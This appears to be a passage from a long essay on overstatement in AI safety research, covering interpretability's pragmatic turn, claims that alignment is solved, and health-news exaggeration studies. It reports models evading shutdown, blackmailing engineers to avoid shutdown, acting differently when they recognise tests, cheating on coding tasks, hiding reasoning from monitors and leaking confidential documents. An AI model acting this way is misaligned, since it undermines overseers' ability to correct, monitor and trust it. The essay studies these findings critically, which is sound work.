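The interpretability tool Nanda liked best for this was a *probe*, a simple statistical test for one concept in a model's internal activity. Probes need so little computation that they can run on every conversation. Wiblin asked about an experiment in which one had apparently caught harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda said this was technically true but less impressive than it sounded, because the probe detected harmful intentions in the *user*, not the model, and few people had yet tried to fool it.

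Commenters mostly liked the idea of layers but doubted some of the ones he chose. A researcher who works on containing untrustworthy AI thought future models might reason in a form people can't read, which would make chain-of-thought monitoring useless. Another commenter suspected that questioning models works well in laboratories because researchers don't train their test models very hard to appear friendly, as companies do with their products.

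### How Nanda changed his mind

Nanda had once published a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. One was auditing models for deception. He described this as much easier than auditing a whole model, and thought researchers could plausibly do it by examining random parts of a network. He meant it as a fallback in case interpretability proved harder than he hoped.

A 2023 forum post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, rejected most of the proposed ways that interpretability could help. Its writer couldn't see how examining random parts of a model would reveal deception. The post also argued against "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a model that is just good at recognising guns, and harmless features can combine to do something harmful.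 There might not even be a deceptive thought to find. The post quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who compared a model with no such thought to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan for doing so, but could still take the chance when it came.

The critic admitted to deliberately overstating some claims and to rebutting some ideas that nobody supported. The latter is attacking a straw man, though the critic did warn readers. Nanda, whose list was the main target, gave feedback before publication.

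By 2025 Nanda had come to accept much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once thought researchers might understand everything important in a model, but that this ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". He had moved from "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". Wiblin, the host, wrote in a summary of the interview that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". This is a little stronger than anything in Nanda's own account, so popularisers can evidently exaggerate a leader's doubts as well as his hopes. Nanda had also said that he didn't want people to give up on the field or cut its funding heavily.

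His team made the change official around 1 December 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, announced that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead start from problems that matter for safety and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

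The main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Lindsey's team measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted that difference, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than this subtraction. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said in cruder words that ambitious reverse engineering had been basically useless for the problem.

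The team pointed out weaknesses in the new approach. In one proxy task, researchers had to find a goal that colleagues had trained into a model, so there was a known answer to check against. But the researchers were also given some of the documents used to plant the goal, so they could do part of the task with a good text search. It is unclear whether the same methods would find a goal that nobody had planted.

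### A revision or a retreat?

A suspicious reader could see the announcement as a retreat to a position that is easier to defend. The team widened its subject from work that is both "mechanistic" and "interpretability" to work that is either. That includes changing a model's internal activity without explaining it, and explaining a model without looking inside. In one of the team's studies, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The researchers read its chain of thought, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to say that allowing shutdown took priority. Gemini then always complied. This is useful work, but almost any successful study of a model would fit a definition this broad. The team also said it couldn't rule out achieving the ambitious goal with more time and money, which leaves it room to return to that goal later.

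The shared name can also make it unclear who believes what. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, treats pragmatic interpretability as an agenda with the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers and lists both Nanda and Amodei under it. Someone who read only that entry might take DeepMind's modest successes as support for Amodei's scan. But the grouping is the survey's own, and Nanda had already said publicly that he didn't expect interpretability to provide that kind of assurance.

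The evidence for an open revision is much stronger. Nanda and his colleagues wrote that complete reverse engineering had been their own goal and that progress had disappointed them. They asked themselves "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" and answered that "in a strictly technical sense" they were. They changed their own research to match and urged others to follow, so quietly returning to the old promise would be embarrassing.

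Readers took *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a real concession. One commenter, who had been sceptical of the field for years, thanked Nanda and observed, "Most people pivot quietly." The same commenter thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the community's deference to Olah. Another complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on the deeper problem of understanding intelligence, but later clarified that this was mostly about other parts of AI safety. This second commenter objected to the new plan, arguing that great discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use and that Newton couldn't have predicted what mechanics would be good for.

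### The researchers who kept the ambitious goal

Leo Gao of OpenAI answered within days, speaking only for himself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defended trying to fully understand how networks work. He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until the fault goes away. Such a fix may hold, he argued, but nobody knows when it will fail, and future AI will probably differ a lot from today's models.

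Gao also thought the ambitious programme had good ways to measure its progress. One strict test replaces all the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still performs as well. On the strongest tests researchers could devise, every existing technique received "a score of precisely zero", so they used weaker tests and tried to make them stricter over time. They had made progress on the weaker tests. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen components with 64 channels each. Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this in new models they had trained to be easier to read, and hadn't yet done it in an ordinary model. Gao granted that full understanding might be impossible.

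A commenter asked Gao what "full understanding" meant. The commenter argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering one question perfectly would be no easier, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changed the answer. That left answers that were merely more robust than the pragmatic ones, and the commenter asked why anyone would call this ambitious "if you've retreated this far back". This is very close to a motte-and-bailey charge against the ambitious side. But the commenter had supplied the weaker definitions, and Gao had admitted in the post that he had no watertight one.

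Others think the pragmatic programme will crowd out understanding altogether. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside models and then have to beat methods that skip it, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. DeepMind's team would probably reply that an explanation should at least predict something that others can test.

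The bolder version also attracts commercial interest. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, wrote in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers can build the tools to turn unreliable AI into intentionally designed systems before superintelligent models are in wide use. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

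### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's team described a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Like Nanda, he stated the old goal plainly before explaining the change.

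His reasons had more to do with need than disappointment. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Reading a model's chain of thought was also becoming less dependable. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

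This weakens one of the layers Nanda was counting on in 2025 and strengthens the case Amodei made in his essay. If developers can learn less from what models write, they have more need to look inside them, even with tools that give only a partial explanation. Basic research has also continued. In October 2026 Anthropic published an improved version of its "Jacobian lens", a method for reading which concepts a model is using partway through its processing.

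Lindsey's update is consistent with Amodei's target for 2027. Amodei had promised to aim for detecting problems, which a team can work on without first understanding everything. In that respect the new priorities are closer to the target than the old ones were. But with 2027 less than a month away, Lindsey still describes monitors that read a model's internal activity as something Anthropic urgently needs to improve, evaluate and deploy.

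## Training models to behave well: is anyone really saying alignment is solved?

Much of the good behaviour of today's chatbots comes from training them on human ratings and written principles. The bold claim is that this training has solved alignment, or that alignment comes by default when companies build useful models. The cautious claim is that the training helps now, but nobody has shown that it will work on systems far more capable than people.

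In the black-box case, critics could quote a venture capital firm telling governments that the problem was solved, but they would have a much harder time finding anyone who says the same about alignment training.

### From human ratings to AI supervisors

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts what people will pick. The usual formula is

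P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

People should be equally likely to prefer either answer if the scores are equal, and should prefer answer A about 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. The first model then answers new questions, and training makes its high-scoring answers more likely.

The effect can be large. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model with over 100 times as many parameters. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, quotes the company's report of this result.

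In a newer variant, developers write down the principles they want a model to follow. A model drafts an answer, compares it with the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewritten version. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models is the best-known example. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces the full text, which puts safety ahead of Claude's own ethical judgement because, Anthropic writes, "we worry that our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail".

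Both methods become less reliable when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A rater who can't follow a long program may reward one that only looks right. According to an optimistic forum post from 2023, everyone working on RLHF acknowledged that it probably wouldn't scale to superhuman models.

Researchers therefore hope to use well-behaved models to help supervise stronger ones, an approach called scalable oversight. In one proposal, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to copies of a trusted model and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, and use copies of that new model in the next round. Another proposal is debate between two AIs.

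### Shlegeris's charge

In an earlier forum post, Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research accused researchers of being vague about what such methods could do. He believed no proposed technique could fix certain problems with aligning superintelligence, even if researchers overcame every practical obstacle. For example, amplification can compete with an unaligned AI only if it can reproduce every useful kind of thinking that AI does, and he doubted that it could.

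Shlegeris still thought the work was worth doing, because people might only need to align slightly superhuman systems and then hand them the rest of the problem, or because the limited methods might become parts of better ones. One reader liked the modest agenda because thinking about how to make a language model honest was far less maddening than choosing goals for the future of the universe.

He complained that researchers often "equivocate" between two claims when describing the work. One is that the research will plausibly help with alignment. The other is that the method might work on weak systems but has foreseeable flaws on strong ones, and tests might not reveal those flaws beforehand.

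Shlegeris then added, in brackets, that a lot of this was probably because the researchers "outright disagree with me" about the second claim. That makes the charge much weaker, because a researcher who doubts that the limits exist is giving an honest opinion rather than equivocating. He didn't name or quote anyone, so readers can't tell how many of the researchers he had met doubted the limits and how many knew about them but avoided mentioning them.

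### Looking for a bold speaker

Quintin Pope's long 2023 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky is an obvious place to look for such a claim. Yudkowsky had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. He compared training to evolution, which gave people a taste for the foods that kept their ancestors alive and left them loving ice cream. Training, he argued, might likewise produce an AI that wants something its designers never intended. Pope replied that people come to like ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits. He thought the lesson for developers was not to reward an AI for bad actions, and wrote, "That's all it would take."

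Pope qualified this remark, which on its own sounds like a claim to have solved the problem. Two sentences later, he said that he wasn't calling it easy, especially since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what they reward. He put the chance of doom at around 5%. He still thought the evidence pointed to alignment being easy, and he expected advances in AI to cause mostly "ordinary engineering challenges" for alignment methods. He defended these bold forecasts himself at great length, but they aren't a claim that the work is finished.

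Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, chose a much bolder title in November 2025, *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*. He argued that models already do roughly what their developers intend, and that more training mostly makes them better at it. In one experiment he cited, researchers cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by rewarding it for passing a lie detector, even though they didn't update the detector as the model learned. In another, a model playing a stock trader almost entirely stopped insider trading once its instructions strongly discouraged it.

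Garriga-Alonso concluded that "the tools we have now will probably suffice" and that people could turn to other problems, such as animal suffering. He quit his safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*.

Even so, he described himself as only "fairly convinced" and asked readers to attack his weak points, which they did. In a footnote to the LessWrong version, he later called his view of insider trading naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post". When a commenter brought up models that resist being shut down, he reviewed some of the experiments and found that a few models sabotaged the shutdown. He conceded that if developers had to deal with each such failure separately, alignment might be hard after all.

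His title also depends on what "by default" means. A casual reader could take it to mean that nobody has to do anything, but in a later exchange with an Anthropic researcher, Garriga-Alonso apparently wrote that "we'd be in terrible shape" if everyone working on alignment quit. He meant that the current level of effort was enough. Another commenter put the chance of alignment by default at about 40%, and defined "default" as hundreds of very smart people working on it day and night. The title is close to Shackel's ambiguous sentence, although even its milder reading is a substantial and disputed claim.

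David Dalrymple is a more surprising optimist, since he was the first author of the 2024 paper that called for formal safety guarantees. Transformer reported that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But even a 5% chance of extinction is too high to call the problem solved.

None of these three said that alignment is solved. Transformer's headline denies that claim, but nobody in the article makes it. A newsletter from spring 2026 explained the idea that models trained on human writing are predisposed towards human values, and immediately added that this isn't enough. Three authors and a newsletter are a small sample, and somebody may well have said something bolder on social media or to a customer. But a critic who attacks "alignment is solved" without quoting anyone who said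 it is attacking a straw man.

Someone has claimed that "alignment will happen by default," and he is an expert rather than an excited follower. He argued for this directly instead of citing more cautious colleagues, so it looks like honest disagreement.

There is some evidence that people in this field gain credibility from one another. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, worked on RLHF at OpenAI. *What just happened?* argues that people took his good predictions and careful thinking as evidence for OpenAI's overall strategy, and that he never publicly corrected them, though it also calls it very normal not to criticise an employer in public. But his reputation helped the claim that OpenAI had a sensible strategy, not that it had solved alignment.

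### Good models now, an unsolved problem later

Researchers inside the labs make quite bold claims about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most of them are "pretty well aligned". He found it a close call whether he would rather trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what an average human would. He would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect, but he thinks alignment will get much harder once models are smarter than the people overseeing them.

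Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, took a similar view in early 2026. He titled his post *Alignment is not solved* and added underneath, "But it increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence came from automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

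Leike called this doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. For superintelligence, he wants people to build a trustworthy AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and let it work out how to align its successors, instead of tackling the problem directly themselves. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

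The weak point is research that nobody can easily score. Leike admitted that his team hadn't made much progress in 2025 on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", which include alignment research. He suggested several workarounds, such as letting models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. A commenter added that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, but many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones, and every part of the work involves small judgements.

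There has been some progress since. In August 2026 Anthropic reported results from AI agents that worked on fixing 10 kinds of alignment failure, and called the results "early positive signals". The company hadn't tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) details what alignment training can and can't do. A year earlier, Anthropic had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mostly because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which hadn't taught the model how to behave when acting on its own with tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human writing, including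 science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first wrote thousands of similar scenarios, each with an unethical shortcut, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the AI didn't take it. This helped surprisingly little. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better. Then the researchers tried conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

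| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| The AI declines the shortcut | 30 million | 15% |
| It declines and reasons about its values | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| It advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The researchers write in their introduction that the advice data reduced misbehaviour "to zero", but their detailed results imply about 1%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

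Two kinds of training reached 1%, but the model trained on advice did better on broader audits, where training on imitations of the test didn't reduce misbehaviour. Developers who train on something close to their test can therefore get an excellent score and no longer be able to tell from the test that something is wrong.

This complicates one of Leike's examples of how effective simple interventions can be. He had written that this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues, who include Leike, report that Sonnet 4.5 reached that level because it was trained on imitations of the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

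They claim little beyond their results. They write that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour, and that aligning superintelligent models "is still an unsolved problem". They add that their techniques aren't enough on their own, and that developers need to monitor models closely during training and check that the rewards encourage the right behaviour.

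### Do today's models behave well?

Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger and Leike disagree about the future but broadly agree that current models are fairly well aligned. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He argued that models cheat on hard tasks and often don't tell users who would obviously want to know. In his experience, AI work on tasks that are hard to check often looks like good progress until someone finds how much is wrong with it. A reader of Garriga-Alonso's post had already pointed out that Opus 4.5, one of the models Leike praised, cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when it was told to report the problem instead.

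Better behaviour on one test can also come with worse behaviour on another. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of a small open model on written rules. On harmful requests disguised as maths problems, the original model gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time and the trained versions at most 1.4%. But on a different test, the share of answers flagged for subtle misalignment rose from 1% to between 15% and 40.5%, depending on the kind of rules. Some were flagged as politically sensitive, which may not mean much, and the researchers found no egregious misalignment on that test. The stronger evidence is that two trained versions forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, given a prompt on which the original model had declined.

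By autumn 2026, people at the labs were publicly doubting the methods too. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said the field had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in an essay on the company's alignment blog.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a November article for Axios, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests, that reinforcement learning was making models better at gaming their rewards, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop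 training new models.

The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people can't show what most employees at two large companies think. But if the sources are right, even the cautious statement that the training works now but may not later is too optimistic about the newest models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

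## What the five cases share and how such gaps form

Critics had some reason to complain in each of the five cases, but no case clearly meets all four requirements for a distributed motte-and-bailey: a bold speaker, a separate cautious speaker, a name they share, and support or credit that passes from one speaker's statement to the other's.

| Case | Who made the bold statement | Who made the cautious one | Did credit pass between them? | Did a leader correct the record? | Weakest part of the test |
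|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Hoogland and Carroll, mainly in their titles | Murfet, and the same two authors further down their posts | Briefly, while Murfet defended the titles | Yes, Murfet did in the comments | Credit, because Murfet soon withdrew his support |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Tegmark and Omohundro | Ammann | Yes, through a paper all three signed | Partly: Ammann stated a narrower claim, but Omohundro kept a broad one | Separate speakers, because several people made both statements |
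| The "black box" claim | Andreessen Horowitz and its co-signatories | Nanda, Gao and Olah | One way, from the research to the firm | Yes, Nanda did, but the firm apparently never told the governments | Shared name |
| Interpretability in 2025 and 2026 | Amodei | Nanda | Little sign of it | Nanda's team announced that it had dropped its own ambitious goal | Credit |
| Alignment training | Garriga-Alonso for "by default"; no clear speaker for "solved" | Hubinger, Leike, and Kutasov and colleagues | Not for either claim | Yes, Hubinger and Leike both wrote in their titles that alignment isn't solved | Bold speaker for "solved", credit for "by default" |

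It is hard for a case to meet two parts of the test at once, that the speakers are separate and that credit passes between them. Credit passes easily between people who write papers together, as the advocates of GSAI did, but such people often sign both the bold statement and the cautious one, so they aren't separate speakers. Andreessen Horowitz was clearly separate from the interpretability researchers, but because of that separation it hardly shared a name with them. A clean example would need people who work independently but whom the public takes for a team. There may be many such people among newsletters and podcasts, where records of who said what are less complete, so five well-documented cases can't show how common the pattern is.

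In four of the five cases, the boldest wording came from people who worked on the subject. Only the black-box claim came mainly from outsiders. This pattern is consistent with research on exaggeration in health news, but not with the usual picture of careful researchers and excitable fans.

### How a claim gets bigger

The simplest mechanism is a title that claims more than the text under it. A title has no room for conditions, and its writer wants people to open the piece. Both popular posts on SLT had such titles, and so did the 2023 paper whose title called provable safety the only path to controllable AGI.

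Rewording a claim can make it much stronger or weaker without any change in the evidence. *RIGOURATE* (2026) presents a tool that scores how far a claim goes beyond the evidence in its own paper, from 0 for a fair claim to 1 for a clear overstatement. James, Xiao and colleagues based the tool on 10,641 claims from machine learning papers. They then reworded a claim from a paper about embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences inside a model. A version in which the researchers "formally prove" that embeddings converge at a single point scored 0.85, while one in which their observations "suggest" that movement towards this point is one of several processes scored 0.1. This demonstration covers only one paper, and the tool learned from labels written by language models, though two human evaluators agreed fairly well with a sample of those labels.

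Such gaps can also form without exaggeration, when a writer uses a technical word in its narrow sense and readers take it in its everyday sense. Readers could easily make this mistake with "generalisation error" in SLT, "guarantee" in GSAI, or Anthropic's "interpretable features". *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a set of recommendations for language researchers who talk to journalists, lists "cognitive terminology" as one of three main challenges.

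Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure this in interpretability. They sorted claims into three levels, which are easiest to see with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** a pattern in the model's internal activity predicts whether it will refuse.
- **Intervention:** changing that pattern changes how often the model refuses.
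- **Counterfactual:** on a particular request, the model would have refused if the pattern had been different. Joshi and colleagues also put claims to have found *the* mechanism of refusal at this level.

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. A pattern may predict refusal only because something earlier in the network causes both. Changing the pattern may produce refusals even though the model normally uses a different mechanism. But researchers often write that a model "encodes" or "represents" refusal, which readers can easily take as a claim at the highest level.

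Of 185 claims in 50 papers, 53.5% used wording that could suggest a higher level than the method supported. Most of these were one level too high, and 12.4% were two levels too high. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), which counts against the idea that researchers make bolder claims at the start of a paper than later on, at least for these verbs. However, the study didn't score titles separately, and it scored "may encode" the same as "encodes".

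The figure is also less exact than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of labels, and the rate fell to 41.9% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used as an example of the problem was strongly worded, but several groups had replicated its findings.

Caveats can also disappear when somebody retells a result. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 chatbot summaries with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as "most participants improved" becoming "the treatment works", which turns a claim about the people in a study into one about everybody. For a set of medical articles, they also compared the chatbots' summaries with ones by human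 experts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the chatbots' summaries. The experts' summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles themselves, so retelling doesn't have to lose the caveats. Asking the chatbots to avoid inaccuracies didn't help, and seems to have made the overgeneralisation slightly worse. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

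Sometimes the qualification is already missing from a paper's own abstract. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education, and found 18,574. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. The typical paper had tested models well behind the best available at the time. If a small, cheap model without tools fails at a diagnosis and the abstract says that AI fails at diagnosis, readers will think AI is less capable than it is. Sceptics can therefore overstate a result as easily as enthusiasts can.

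### Two audiences, two questions

Funders ask why the work would matter if it succeeded, while technical critics ask whether it can succeed. A researcher may honestly describe the ambitious version of the agenda to funders and the modest version to critics. The problem arises when somebody combines the importance of the ambitious version with the feasibility of the modest one, which was Zac Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about GSAI.

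An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the ambitious version of a project would be worth 100 units and has a 2% chance of working, for an expected value of 2. The modest version would be worth 5 units and has a 60% chance, for an expected value of 3. Someone who combines the 100 from the funding pitch with the 60% from the technical discussion will value the project at 60, at least twenty times its expected value under either version, even though both numbers were accurate where they first appeared.

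This is harder to measure than a bold verb because the two answers are usually in different documents, one of which may be a private grant proposal. It also needn't involve bad faith, as Omohundro's open answer to a similar complaint showed.

### Readers choose the exciting version

Even if every author wrote both bold and careful pieces, readers could create a gap by sharing mostly the bold ones. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) looked for this among 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025.

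An abstract may be bold simply because the paper's results are strong. To separate style from content, the researchers had a language model write 30 new abstracts for each paper from the same methods and results, in styles ranging from very cautious to very grand. Another model judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of the 30, and an abstract judged stronger than most of them got a high score for boldness. Human judges agreed with the model in 88% of a sample of comparisons.

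Boldness had almost no relationship with peer reviewers' ratings. But each extra point of boldness, on a scale from about −5 to 5, was associated with about 25 more citations and with more posts in news outlets and on social media. An extra point in the average reviewer's rating was associated with about 89 more citations. Boldness probably mattered less to reviewers because they read the whole paper, while most other people read only the abstract. Qiu and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' ratings, subfield and year, but not for the authors' fame. A famous laboratory might write bolder abstracts and also get more citations for other reasons.

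Posts with bold titles don't always do well on forums. Carroll's title was about as bold as Hoogland's, but his post received about a seventh as many points on LessWrong.

AI writing tools may be adding to the problem. Abstracts became sharply bolder after 2023, and among those from 2024 and 2025, an estimated 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth was AI-written, compared with 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts words that stress qualities such as novelty and importance in abstracts at NeurIPS, another leading conference. The count rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and the gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022. Word counts don't show whether the results deserved the praise, but Qiu and colleagues found a similar rise when they held the content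 fixed.

### Where exaggeration enters health news

Researchers have studied this question for longer in medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. It counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the article. For example, an article might report that people who drink more wine have higher rates of a cancer, and the release might say that wine increases the risk of cancer.

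| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories with it, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals, cells or simulations applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These rates, applied to the numbers of stories in the study, imply that 70% to 90% of the exaggerated stories followed a release exaggerated in the same way. Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but most of it was already in the releases. University scientists usually help draft these releases and approve them.

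Exaggeration in press releases didn't clearly increase news coverage. Releases with causal claims that went beyond the article led to at least one news story 57% of the time, compared with 50% for other releases, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. The press officer and the journalist might each have exaggerated because the research paper was exciting. Sumner and colleagues also couldn't know how much coverage an exaggerated release would have received with more careful wording. Perhaps press officers exaggerated when the research was dull, and the exaggeration brought it coverage it would otherwise have lacked.

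Later studies mostly agreed. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from major journals and found lower rates of exaggeration, 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims, but the news again tended to follow the release. When the researchers combined these releases with the earlier ones, they found that the news was much more likely to include caveats when the release did, and that releases with caveats didn't get less coverage.

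*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original study with 348 British university releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were nearly identical, with 82% of stories exaggerated after an exaggerated release and 16% after other releases. The result for animal research also held up, but the one for advice didn't. The researchers suspected their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study linked chocolate to better health and the press officer sensibly added a warning not to eat too much, the warning counted as exaggeration.

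They also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases. The news there followed the releases in the same way, but the result for coverage differed, with exaggerated releases about 1.5 times more likely to get into the news. It is therefore unclear whether exaggeration attracts journalists.

### A trial with real press releases

An experiment can separate the effect of the press release from the effect of the research. In *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), nine British press offices sent in 312 releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which edits each would get. One edit matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" for correlations and direct claims for experiments. Another added a plain statement of whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both edits,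 while the control group got a harmless change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could reject any suggestion.

The edits had a small effect on news headlines, which matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to align the release with it and 52% when they hadn't. The main claims in the stories showed no clear difference.

The trial had trouble detecting an effect because the press offices had already become more careful. About 70% of headlines matched the evidence in releases without this edit, compared with 76% in releases with it, so journalists in both groups saw similar headlines. Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final content, regardless of their original group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. A statement about cause and effect appeared in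 20% of stories when the release included one, and in fewer than 1% when it didn't.

These larger differences have the same weakness as the earlier studies, because the comparison no longer uses the random assignment and careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways. But it would be odd if the releases had no influence, since journalists read them and often copy from them. In both comparisons, careful wording didn't noticeably reduce coverage.

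*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported that exaggerated causal claims became less common after the 2014 study. That study may have contributed to the decline, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

### Why forum posts are different

The health studies suggest looking for overstatement close to the researchers, before the public retells their claims. This fits SLT and GSAI well but fits the black-box claim poorly, because nobody has traced that claim to an exaggerated announcement by interpretability researchers.

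The comparison has another limit. In health research, a study's design shows fairly well which verb is justified. A correlation supports "is linked to", and a good experiment can support "causes". No study design can justify a forecast such as "alignment will happen by default", so even a very bold forecast isn't an exaggeration in the sense that the press-release studies measured.

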